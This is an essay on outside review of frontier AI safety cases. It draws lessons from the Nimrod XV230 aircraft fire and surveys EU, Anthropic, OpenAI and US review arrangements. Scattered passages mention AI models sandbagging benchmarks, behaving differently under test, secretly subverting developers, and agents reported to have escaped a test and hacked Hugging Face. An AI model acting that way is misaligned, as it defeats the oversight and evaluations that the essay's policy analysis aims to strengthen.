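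This record is a good reason to trust SecureBio's competence, but a regulator could easily count its judgement more than once. If one of its tests makes models look less capable than they are, the same error could affect Anthropic's assessment, SecureBio's review of that assessment and a government's evaluation. In October 2026, SecureBio was reviewing the biological chapter of the August report under terms that require Anthropic's approval to publish. A second team running its own tests would add more than another reviewer of the same results. Governments are probably best placed to assemble such a team, since they already vet scientists for secret work.

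None of this secrecy applies to whether a filter is running. A software auditor with no training in biology can check that, which leaves the few qualified biologists free for questions only they can judge. Once Anthropic had repaired any faults, it could publish the date and result of every filter test on every platform without helping anyone make a weapon.

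## The Nimrod aircraft safety case and its independent adviser

Anthropic found no clear misuse from the months when its filters were off, so nobody can say what an earlier check would have prevented. The consequences of a poor safety case are much clearer for the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. The Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the fleet in 2005. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented it.

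### The fire

Eleven minutes after XV230 refuelled in mid-air, its crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. They turned towards Kandahar, but their last radio message came five minutes after the first warning, and another pilot soon reported that the aircraft had exploded.

Fuel had probably overflowed during the refuelling and reached a very hot air duct. Engineers had introduced the danger in three stages. They fitted the original duct in about 1969, added a cooling system connected to it in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989.

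Enemy forces nearby cut short the investigation at the crash site. Photographs and crucial recording equipment survived, but most of the wreckage later disappeared. BAE Systems, which had inherited the design, said in response to the review that the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel, but was less certain where the fuel came from. The faults in the safety case are in its documents, so they do not depend on the exact cause.

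### Three organisations and one safety case

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The Nimrod safety case cost £400,000. BAE Systems wrote the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the third and accepted BAE's work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a training company's republication of the review's executive summary, says that BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" (unresolved) and 30% "unclassified" (not rated for risk). Hazard H73, the danger of fire from the duct, was both open and unclassified. For many of the unfinished hazards, BAE had written only that further work was needed.

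At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not reveal how much was missing. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and its staff asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ then signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The project team did not read the reports carefully either, and had put a fairly junior person in charge of the task without proper supervision. It signed off BAE's work and later rated the outstanding risks itself, labelling H73 "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought plainly wrong.

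Each organisation could assume that another would deal with the gaps. BAE had recommended further work and might have expected its customer to arrange it. The project team had the manufacturer's report and an adviser's signature. QinetiQ never clarified its role. The project team should also have appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the whole case, but failed to do so properly. As a result, three organisations accepted a document that nobody outside BAE had read carefully.

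### The belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a formality.

Thirty years without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. A fleet with a 5% chance each year of losing an aircraft to a fire of this kind would still have about a 21% chance of going 30 years without such a loss. The relevant record was also shorter, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began in 2001. At the same annual risk, a fleet would have a 54% chance of going 12 years without a loss.

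In 1998 the Inspectorate of Flight Safety reviewed the fleet and warned of low staffing, declining experience and a growing conflict between resources and demands. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of Haddon-Cave's review, quotes meeting notes in which these concerns were dismissed as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The inspectorate later disappeared in a series of ministry reorganisations. In November 2004, before the safety case was complete, the same type of duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

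The people responsible were under heavy pressure. The ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years, while the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan required more flying. The project team's leader told the review that he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a layer of airworthiness supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that the pressure partly explained the team's failures but did not think it excused them. The team's experience suggests that a busy customer may not read what an adviser has skipped.

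### Checks that would have been cheap

Several simple checks could have exposed the problem before XV230's last flight:

1. The project team could have asked BAE how many hazards were still open or unclassified. An honest answer would have shown that BAE had not finished.
2. Anyone could have opened the reports at random. With 40% of the hazards open, a reader who looked up five would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one.
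3. The project team could have asked QinetiQ which reports it had read. The answer was none.
4. After the duct ruptured on XV227, the team could have looked up what the safety case said about that duct.

The first check depends on BAE's honesty, but the second does not. Neither requires any knowledge of aircraft design.

Finding H73 itself would have been harder. Haddon-Cave knew where the fire had started, but a reader in 2004 would have seen one unfinished entry among many. Sorting the hazards by severity would not have helped, because BAE had not rated this one. A reader needed to start with the unclassified hazards or by inspecting the aircraft itself. *DesCert* (2022), a report on certifying complex systems, argues that the safety case distracted people from the simple requirement that fuel must not meet a source of ignition outside the engines' combustion chambers. An engineer could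 have gone through the aircraft compartment by compartment, asking where the two might meet.

The expected benefit of these checks easily exceeds their cost. Suppose a specialist would have charged £20,000 to read the reports, a twentieth of the price of the safety case. If the loss of an aircraft and its crew counts as a loss of £50 million, the reading would have been worthwhile if it lowered the chance of such a loss by one in 2,500. Nobody at the ministry seems to have rejected the check as too expensive; they thought QinetiQ was already doing it.

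### How an adviser can make things worse

An adviser who would sign any safety case provides no evidence that a system is safe. QinetiQ's signature looked like a second opinion, but QinetiQ had not even read the source, which makes this an extreme version of the problem of experts who share a source.

An empty endorsement can also discourage other people from checking. Suppose a project team would read the reports carefully 60% of the time without an adviser, but only 20% of the time with one, because it expects the adviser to read them. If the adviser reads nothing, the chance that anybody reads the reports falls from 60% to 20%. The adviser would have to read them half the time to bring it back to 60%. Haddon-Cave said the Nimrod team had "outsourced its thinking", though nobody can know whether it would have been more careful without QinetiQ.

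QinetiQ was supposed to act as the ministry's independent "conscience", as The Independent reported. Being a separate company from BAE did not ensure that it did. Haddon-Cave's review was in some respects less formally independent. Hugh Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* points out that the review team had no statutory powers, worked in the ministry's own building and included some of its staff. The review nevertheless blamed the ministry and named individuals. An evaluator's legal separation from a developer is therefore a poor guide to how independently it will judge, and its record of finding fault is probably a better one.

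An adviser can reduce the harm by stating in its sign-off which documents it read, which claims it tested and which it accepted without checking. If QinetiQ had written "we have not read the reports" above its signature, the project team could hardly have treated the signature as assurance.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

Haddon-Cave investigated the Nimrod because one had crashed, so his findings about it cannot be used to estimate how often safety cases or their reviewers fail. He also found faults in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases. Consultants wrote some of them, possibly without ever having seen the aircraft. Writers set out to confirm that an aircraft was safe, and auditors tended to examine how a safety case had been produced and neglect its content. But the ministry did not lose most of the aircraft with faulty safety cases, so a badly written safety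 case is a weak predictor of disaster, though it is a good reason to look again.

*Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) found little serious research on whether the effort spent on safety cases in general would do more good elsewhere. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and accounts of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes. Some engineers think strict, detailed standards for each industry would work better. Habli and colleagues add that poor evidence does not prove safety cases fail, and that most other safety methods have not been shown to work either.

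Evidence is lacking partly because catastrophic failures are rare, as *Ethical Assurance* (2021) notes, and partly because industries write safety cases in very different ways. Suppose safety cases halve the accident rate, from one per 1,000 aircraft-years to one per 2,000. If a researcher follows two fleets for 5,000 aircraft-years each, one with safety cases and one without, there is still about a 23% chance that the fleet with safety cases will have at least as many accidents as the other. Few researchers could get even this much data on comparable fleets.

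The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases may do harm beyond their cost, partly because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. In a review of her paper, Wilkinson replied that published data, for example from the North Sea, did not support her criticism of safety cases in offshore oil and gas, and that the paper gave too much space to the Nimrod. The second complaint is fair, because one famous failure is not enough to judge a method. The Nimrod better supports the narrower claim that a safety case provides little protection if the people who are supposed to read it don't.

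British authorities decided to keep using safety cases but reform them. According to Haddon-Cave's December 2009 statement, the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including an independent airworthiness authority. He had also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and having the ministry write them itself, with more help from people who fly and maintain the aircraft. The nuclear regulator ONR now gives its inspectors an appendix on the Nimrod safety case's shortcomings. These reforms are sensible, but they are not evidence that safety cases have since prevented accidents.

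### How far the comparison applies to AI

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers face the same organisational pressures that preceded the Challenger space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. "Normalisation of deviance" means getting used to warning signs because they have not yet led to disaster. The paper also warns that organisations can comply fully with their safety processes and still cause a catastrophe.

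Their examples have the same limitation as the Nimrod case, since they chose disasters that had happened. The Nimrod case also supports a slightly different conclusion, because QinetiQ did not fully follow its process. Its sign-off broke the relevant regulations and standards, and someone who only checked whether the required reading had been done would have found the failure.

The Nimrod should have been easier to check than an AI model. Engineers have long understood that fuel burns when it touches hot metal. They also had decades of maintenance records and could open a panel to look at the duct. An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, which was not a concern with the duct. The Nimrod's reviewers had adequate methods and failed through lack of effort. Reviewers of AI can fail in that way too, but they can also work hard and still miss a danger because nobody yet has a good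 test for it.

The ministry could have changed the Nimrod's pipes or stopped refuelling it in mid-air, but an AI developer may have no known way to rule out some hazards, such as a model hiding its abilities. If evaluators reject every safety case with open hazards, developers will be tempted to relabel them, as the project team did when it called H73 "tolerable". Evaluators should ask how many hazards are open and why, and be more suspicious of a hazard that someone has closed without new evidence than of one left open.

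A good operating record is also less informative for AI than for aircraft, because developers replace or modify their models several times a year and each new version starts with little record of its own. Nimrods flew for decades before the fire, and even that record was little evidence that equipment added later was safe. METR drew some reassurance from Claude Opus 4.6's weeks of public use without a major incident.

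METR's reviews of Anthropic's arguments and the external review of DeepMind's safety case were much more thorough than QinetiQ's work. The greater danger is that a regulator or customer will see "externally reviewed" and assume the reviewers covered everything.

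## Rules and agreements that govern outside review

The Ministry of Defence had to have a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft and an independent adviser to examine it, but nobody made sure that the adviser read the documents. The rules for frontier AI are looser. In most places the developer decides whether outsiders review its safety claims, who the reviewers are and what they see.

### When the European Union requires a review

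The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" (roughly, a risk large enough to affect the whole European market or public safety). According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a company can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria.

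Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, published in July 2025, a company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. There are two exemptions:

- **The model is similarly safe or safer.** The company can skip the outside tests for a risk if the new model is at least as safe, with regard to that risk, as a reference model it already has good grounds to consider safe. The new model must not score higher on the relevant benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that would foreseeably increase the risk.
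- **The company cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The exemption for similar models makes sense under the expected-value rule, because a check is worth little when the system is very probably safe, though its value also depends on how many unsafe models it catches. In the earlier worked example, an unsafe release costs $5,000 million and withholding a safe model costs $100 million. If the model has a 0.003 probability of being unsafe, a check that catches 40% of unsafe models is worth nothing, while one that catches 90% with the same false-alarm rate is worth about $3.5 million. The exemption could therefore rule out good checks as well as poor ones. It also relies on the developer's own comparison of the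 two models, and a model that deliberately underperforms on benchmarks would look similar to its predecessor.

The exemption for a failed search is harder to defend. There is little point in requiring a check by somebody unqualified. But if the regulator in the worked example thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, it should withhold the model unless it can get a good check. Under the Code, the developer only has to take the uncertainty into account. A developer that dislikes scrutiny could also offer terms that no good evaluator would accept, then report that it had found nobody. The AI Office could make this harder by asking to see the terms the developer offered and its reasons for rejecting applicants.

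### When Anthropic's policy requires a review

Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic must commission a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research. Redactions are significant if someone who reads only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report's conclusions. The chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the redactions are significant.

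The Trust is a group of people who help choose Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of all or part of any risk report, and the reviewers need its approval. The review can be private, so the public may never learn its findings, but the Trust would learn them and could press the board to act.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, called the "highly capable" condition "a very high bar". Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, but this may not settle whether the condition applies. The policy requires a review when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, whereas the announcement was based on the company's overall pace of progress and on future models. Anthropic could therefore argue that no existing model counts as highly capable.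 The next risk report, due by February 2027 under the company's own timetable, will show how Anthropic interprets its rule.

When the rule applies, reviewers get every section of the report, though Anthropic may divide the sections among several reviewers. It may withhold only what it must to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive has already approved the report, so the review is most useful if the company is willing to reverse a decision. Anthropic says it hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board sees the report.

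Anthropic has also promised a separate review, about once a year, of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This kind of review would have caught QinetiQ signing off reports it had not read, but it would probably have missed the absent biological filters, because Anthropic could follow every procedure for writing a risk report and still leave a platform out of the report.

Other companies have promised less. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken largely from older industries. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to prove that a company has broken its promise. The scores cover only written commitments,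 and some companies may do more than they have promised.

### Requirements in the United States

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers models they use only internally, but it does not require them to commission an outside review. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives developers a reason to promise less, since a company that never mentions outside review cannot be fined for skipping it. The fine is also small. A developer that gained $20 million by avoiding an awkward review would still keep $19 million after paying the maximum fine for one violation.

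At the federal level, the main commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies for four layers of protection:

1. controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
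2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
4. a committee of independent directors who receive reports from all of them

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. A company could satisfy it with a narrow review by an evaluator of its choice. Still, the request that outsiders check whether controls work is a good one, because a reviewer who took it literally would have to test the controls as well as read about them.

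Courts can also force a company to open its records, but only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked the software company Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the hack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A lawsuit can produce internal messages that no voluntary reviewer would see, but they may come years too late to affect a release.

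### How well the triggers track the value of a check

Most of the rules take some account of the harm at stake, the uncertainty and the quality of the check, but none requires anyone to calculate the value of a check.

| Rule | Harm at stake | Uncertainty | Quality of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Covers each systemic risk separately | Exempts models similar to one considered safe | Sets qualifications, but excuses a failed search |
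| Anthropic's automatic trigger | Covers only models past the automated-research threshold | Applies when redactions stop readers judging for themselves | Requires expertise and bars conflicts of interest |
| The Trust's power to demand a review | Left to the Trust | Left to the Trust | The Trust approves the reviewers |
| White House Accord | Covers all frontier models | Ignored | Requires only independence |

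Anthropic's condition about redactions is the most original of these. One reviewer with access to secret evidence can add a great deal when that evidence is decisive. A paid reviewer adds less when the public version of a report contains everything important, because hundreds of outsiders can examine it for free.

The other condition, that the model has crossed the threshold for automated research, leaves a gap. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon but had not crossed that threshold, Anthropic's report on it would not trigger a review, however heavily redacted. Anthropic's February 2026 report, which was wrong about the biological filters, did not meet the conditions for review. The Trust's power covers this gap only if the Trust suspects a problem.

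A rule that followed the formula exactly might work worse than these crude ones. It would need an estimate of the probability that the system is unsafe, and the developer has both the most information and the strongest motive to understate it. A fixed rule also avoids the problem in inspection games, where evaluators are tempted to stop checking once developers behave well. The EU's requirement wastes some money on models that are obviously safe, but it prevents developers from avoiding review just because they are confident.

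Brundage and colleagues suggest a better combination, in which auditors examine slow-moving matters such as a company's governance at regular intervals and carry out an extra review after a major release or serious incident. Automatic monitoring would cover settings that can change overnight. Each finding would list the assumptions behind it and lapse when they stopped being true. This ties the timing of checks to changes in the system, when old reasons for confidence are most likely to be out of date.

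### Anthropic's three tiers

A requirement for review achieves little if the reviewer sees only what the company has already published. In October 2026 Anthropic described three tiers of access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. Those in the top tier have roughly the same access as an employee and similar publication rights to the middle tier.

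METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, desks in Anthropic's office and the internal tools that the company's own risk assessors use. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks, except about customers' data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

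Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR had less freedom to publish in its earlier work. Anthropic could have vetoed the second sabotage review, and it could remove any non-public information from the assessment of how much AI had accelerated the company's research.

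The right to complain about a redaction is useful even though readers cannot see the missing text, because they will trust Anthropic's reports less if METR often calls redactions unjustified. This gives Anthropic a reason to avoid bad redactions, provided METR is willing to annoy the company. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open.

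SecureBio, in the lowest tier, has much weaker rights. Anthropic has said that an evaluator of frontier models needs expertise, independence from the company, enough access, and freedom to publish without prior restrictions. SecureBio's review of the biological chapter does not meet the last condition. Anthropic could protect dangerous biological details with the same narrow redactions it applies to METR. It has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review.

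### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The company had been much more restrictive in June. METR (2026) disclosed that it had tested the model GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each for a different job.

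- **Apollo Research** has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.
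- **Transluce** is spending six weeks on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests for misaligned behaviour. Both sides intend a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include how the results affect decisions to release a model.
- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

Unlike the others, Goodfire writes mainly for OpenAI's staff, and thezvi thinks its job looks a lot like contract work. The work could make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer or regulator should not count it as a second opinion on a safety case.

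Apollo's assessment is organised around four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The four claims support one another, so Apollo can learn more from checking them together than from checking each alone. For instance, a clean record of internal use is reassuring only if OpenAI would have noticed an attempt. If models made one serious attempt in the past year and OpenAI's monitors had a 30% chance of detecting it, there would be a 70% chance that the record looked clean anyway.

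This is a sensible way to examine one part of a safety case, but it leaves the choice of questions largely to the company. A year earlier, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI defined outside assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence to claims about its models' critical capabilities and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own criteria and change the scope when they find something unexpected. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If OpenAI had a gap like Anthropic's missing filters, these assessors would have little reason to look for it.

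METR's role at OpenAI is narrower than METR wanted. In October it had proposed a broad search for misaligned behaviour, with the kind of access to a developer's code and computing systems that an employee doing similar research would have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that its agreement with METR was less expansive. The article also criticises OpenAI for setting different terms for each assessor and, in many cases, approving the individual members of the team.

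### What assessors may publish and whom they may ask

The rights of METR at Anthropic and of two assessors at OpenAI differ most in their dealings with staff.

| | Talking to staff | Publishing findings |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employees can speak to it as to a colleague, apart from a few excluded subjects | No veto; redactions in narrow, agreed categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI selects the staff; Apollo can ask for others | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence |
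| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI approves the researchers in advance | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and it will list the questions it could not assess. It helps to read that list before the conclusions.

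Apollo's most unusual restriction is that it cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week in October. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the monitor's records. If OpenAI has not shared those records, Apollo has to ask the company to confirm the engineer's account in a formal attestation. This rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge. An attestation is also better evidence than a remark in a meeting, because it commits the company to a statement that could later prove false.

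OpenAI can refuse to confirm a statement even when the engineer is right, but the refusal is still informative. Suppose a reader thinks the engineer is equally likely to be right or mistaken, and that OpenAI would refuse to confirm 80% of accurate damaging statements and 30% of mistaken ones. A refusal would then raise the probability that the engineer is right from 50% to about 73%. But readers can make this estimate only if Apollo says what the statement was about. If its report records only that OpenAI refused three times, they can't tell whether the refusals concerned only trivial matters or included a serious one.

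The choice of interviewees matters even more. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Suppose five of 50 relevant employees know about a problem. Ten randomly chosen interviewees would include at least one of them about 69% of the time. If OpenAI approves none of the five, perhaps without knowing that there is a problem, the interviews will not reveal it.

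Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would help an evaluator learn what employees worry about without asking anyone's permission. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it has a process for giving them formal statements on things they learned informally.

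This can fairly be called a pilot, and OpenAI has given these groups more access than most developers give anyone. But they cannot choose whom to talk to, so they do not have the employee-like access that Altman promised. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff and tell the public about any limits on access. Private interviews would probably be the easiest improvement, because they require no new software and need not expose anything beyond what the employee is already allowed to know.

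### The dismissals at OpenAI

Interviews are useful only if employees are willing to speak. Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during an outside investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

The researchers say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no details and nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He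 took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed the violations, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group, and that there was a further breach of trust the researchers' statements did not mention. It has not said publicly what that breach was.

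In an open letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside evaluators and to protect open discussion between those evaluators and its staff. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with those recommendations. When the company announced its November agreements, all three said it was retreating from Altman's promise.

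Outsiders cannot tell who is right because both accounts depend on conversations and records that neither side has published. A company needs to dismiss people who leak secrets, and it may be unable to describe the leak without making it worse. OpenAI could still have given the researchers a written explanation. Korbak says he received none, and his claim is specific enough that OpenAI could rebut it with a document if it is false.

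The effect on evaluators may be the same whoever is right. OpenAI's staff would have reason to be careful even if they believed the company, since they do not know exactly what the three dismissed employees did wrong. Suppose five employees know about a problem and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it to an assessor. The chance that at least one does is about 97%. If the dismissals make people more cautious and each has only a 20% chance of speaking up, the chance that at least one does falls to about 67%.

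Clear written rules would help both sides. Anthropic tells its staff which subjects they must not discuss with METR, so employees know in advance whether a conversation is allowed. In its policy, the company also promises to protect people from retaliation if they report breaches of the policy, and it bars agreements that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. Nobody has yet tested these promises in a dispute as bitter as the one at OpenAI.

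### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

METR accepts no payment from AI companies, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR said that Anthropic, OpenAI and others had given it non-public access and computing credits. An evaluator can hardly avoid such help, because testing a large model is expensive and only the developer can supply an unreleased one. METR's dependence on future access is more serious, because its reputation rests largely on seeing things that other outsiders cannot.

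Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports advise against groups whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on companies like Anthropic continuing to work with them. They also forbid reviewers to have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, such as being their partner or housemate. The same ban applies to everyone above a reviewer in their organisation. Because the field is small, one relationship between a director and an Anthropic employee could disqualify an entire group. That would be a serious loss, but a lenient review by a friend could do more harm.

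The companies also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for reviewers it appoints under its policy, but no comparable body appears to have approved OpenAI's choice of the four assessors. Letting a developer choose is dangerous when it can learn in advance which evaluator will be most lenient. Suppose a system is unsafe and each evaluator has a 60% chance of objecting to it. A developer that hires one at random has a 40% chance of a favourable report. If it can privately learn the views of three who judge independently and then hire the most favourable, the chance rises to about 78%.

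Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with public disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers. They also want governments to create an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accountants of listed companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. One option would be a levy on all developers. An independent body could then choose the evaluator, so a developer would gain nothing by threatening to hire a different one.

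### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels, which run from AAL-1 to AAL-4.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and an assessment of the company as a whole. Depending on the audit's scope, auditors at any level might need access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. Higher levels require more of this access and leave fewer assumptions.

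The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The two highest levels are not yet achievable. To rule out deception at AAL-4, an auditor could not rely on the company's records alone, because the company controls them. The auditor would need a way to verify, for example, that the list of training runs is complete and that the model they tested is the one customers use.

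By this standard, Apollo and Transluce's work at OpenAI seems closest to AAL-1, since each group examines a limited part of the company's activities with people and material the company has approved. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is closer to AAL-2. Its staff can look at incidents and practices across the company and compare what managers say with internal records. However, they cannot see the models' architecture, and they depend on Anthropic's systems to see everything else.

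The levels would be most useful to people who never read the full audit. A hospital manager learns almost nothing from "externally reviewed", but would learn from "AAL-1, covering one model in March" that the auditor took much on trust and looked at one system. A single grade can mislead, though, when an audit is deep in one area and shallow in another. METR might reach AAL-2 on sabotage risk at Anthropic and still know little about biological weapons risk. An auditor should therefore give a level for each kind of risk.

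### Whether a few small groups can cover large companies

When Anthropic announced METR's new access, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (Global Security Mag, *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*). Anthropic had compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell replied that banks get teams of examiners who rotate and draw on decades of experience. With employee-level access, METR's staff also have as much to read as an employee does. Krell expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up and to leave something important unreviewed.

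The investigation of the Hugging Face hack supports him. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research initially had two days at OpenAI's offices, later extended to six. That is at most 18 person-days on site, compared with 78 person-days for the review of DeepMind's safety case. Mother Jones reports that the team had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, said the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

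AI agents may quickly get better at searching the records, so this part of the problem could shrink. Relying on them is risky, though, if they come from the company under investigation or share its models' faults. Planting a few known incidents in the files would show how many the agents miss.

Even so, Korbak credits the small team with revealing the scale of the incident. METR's spring 2026 assessment of four large developers, which it described as a pilot, covered only one month. That was too little time to examine four companies closely, but the assessment gave the public a comparison that no company could have produced alone. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report said otherwise.

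Six people can also do more in a full year than Krell implies. Working 220 days each, they have 1,320 person-days, enough for about 17 reviews of the same length as the review of DeepMind's safety case. That should cover Anthropic's two to four risk reports a year and leave time to investigate incidents. They could not inspect everything the company does, but bank regulators don't inspect everything a bank does either.

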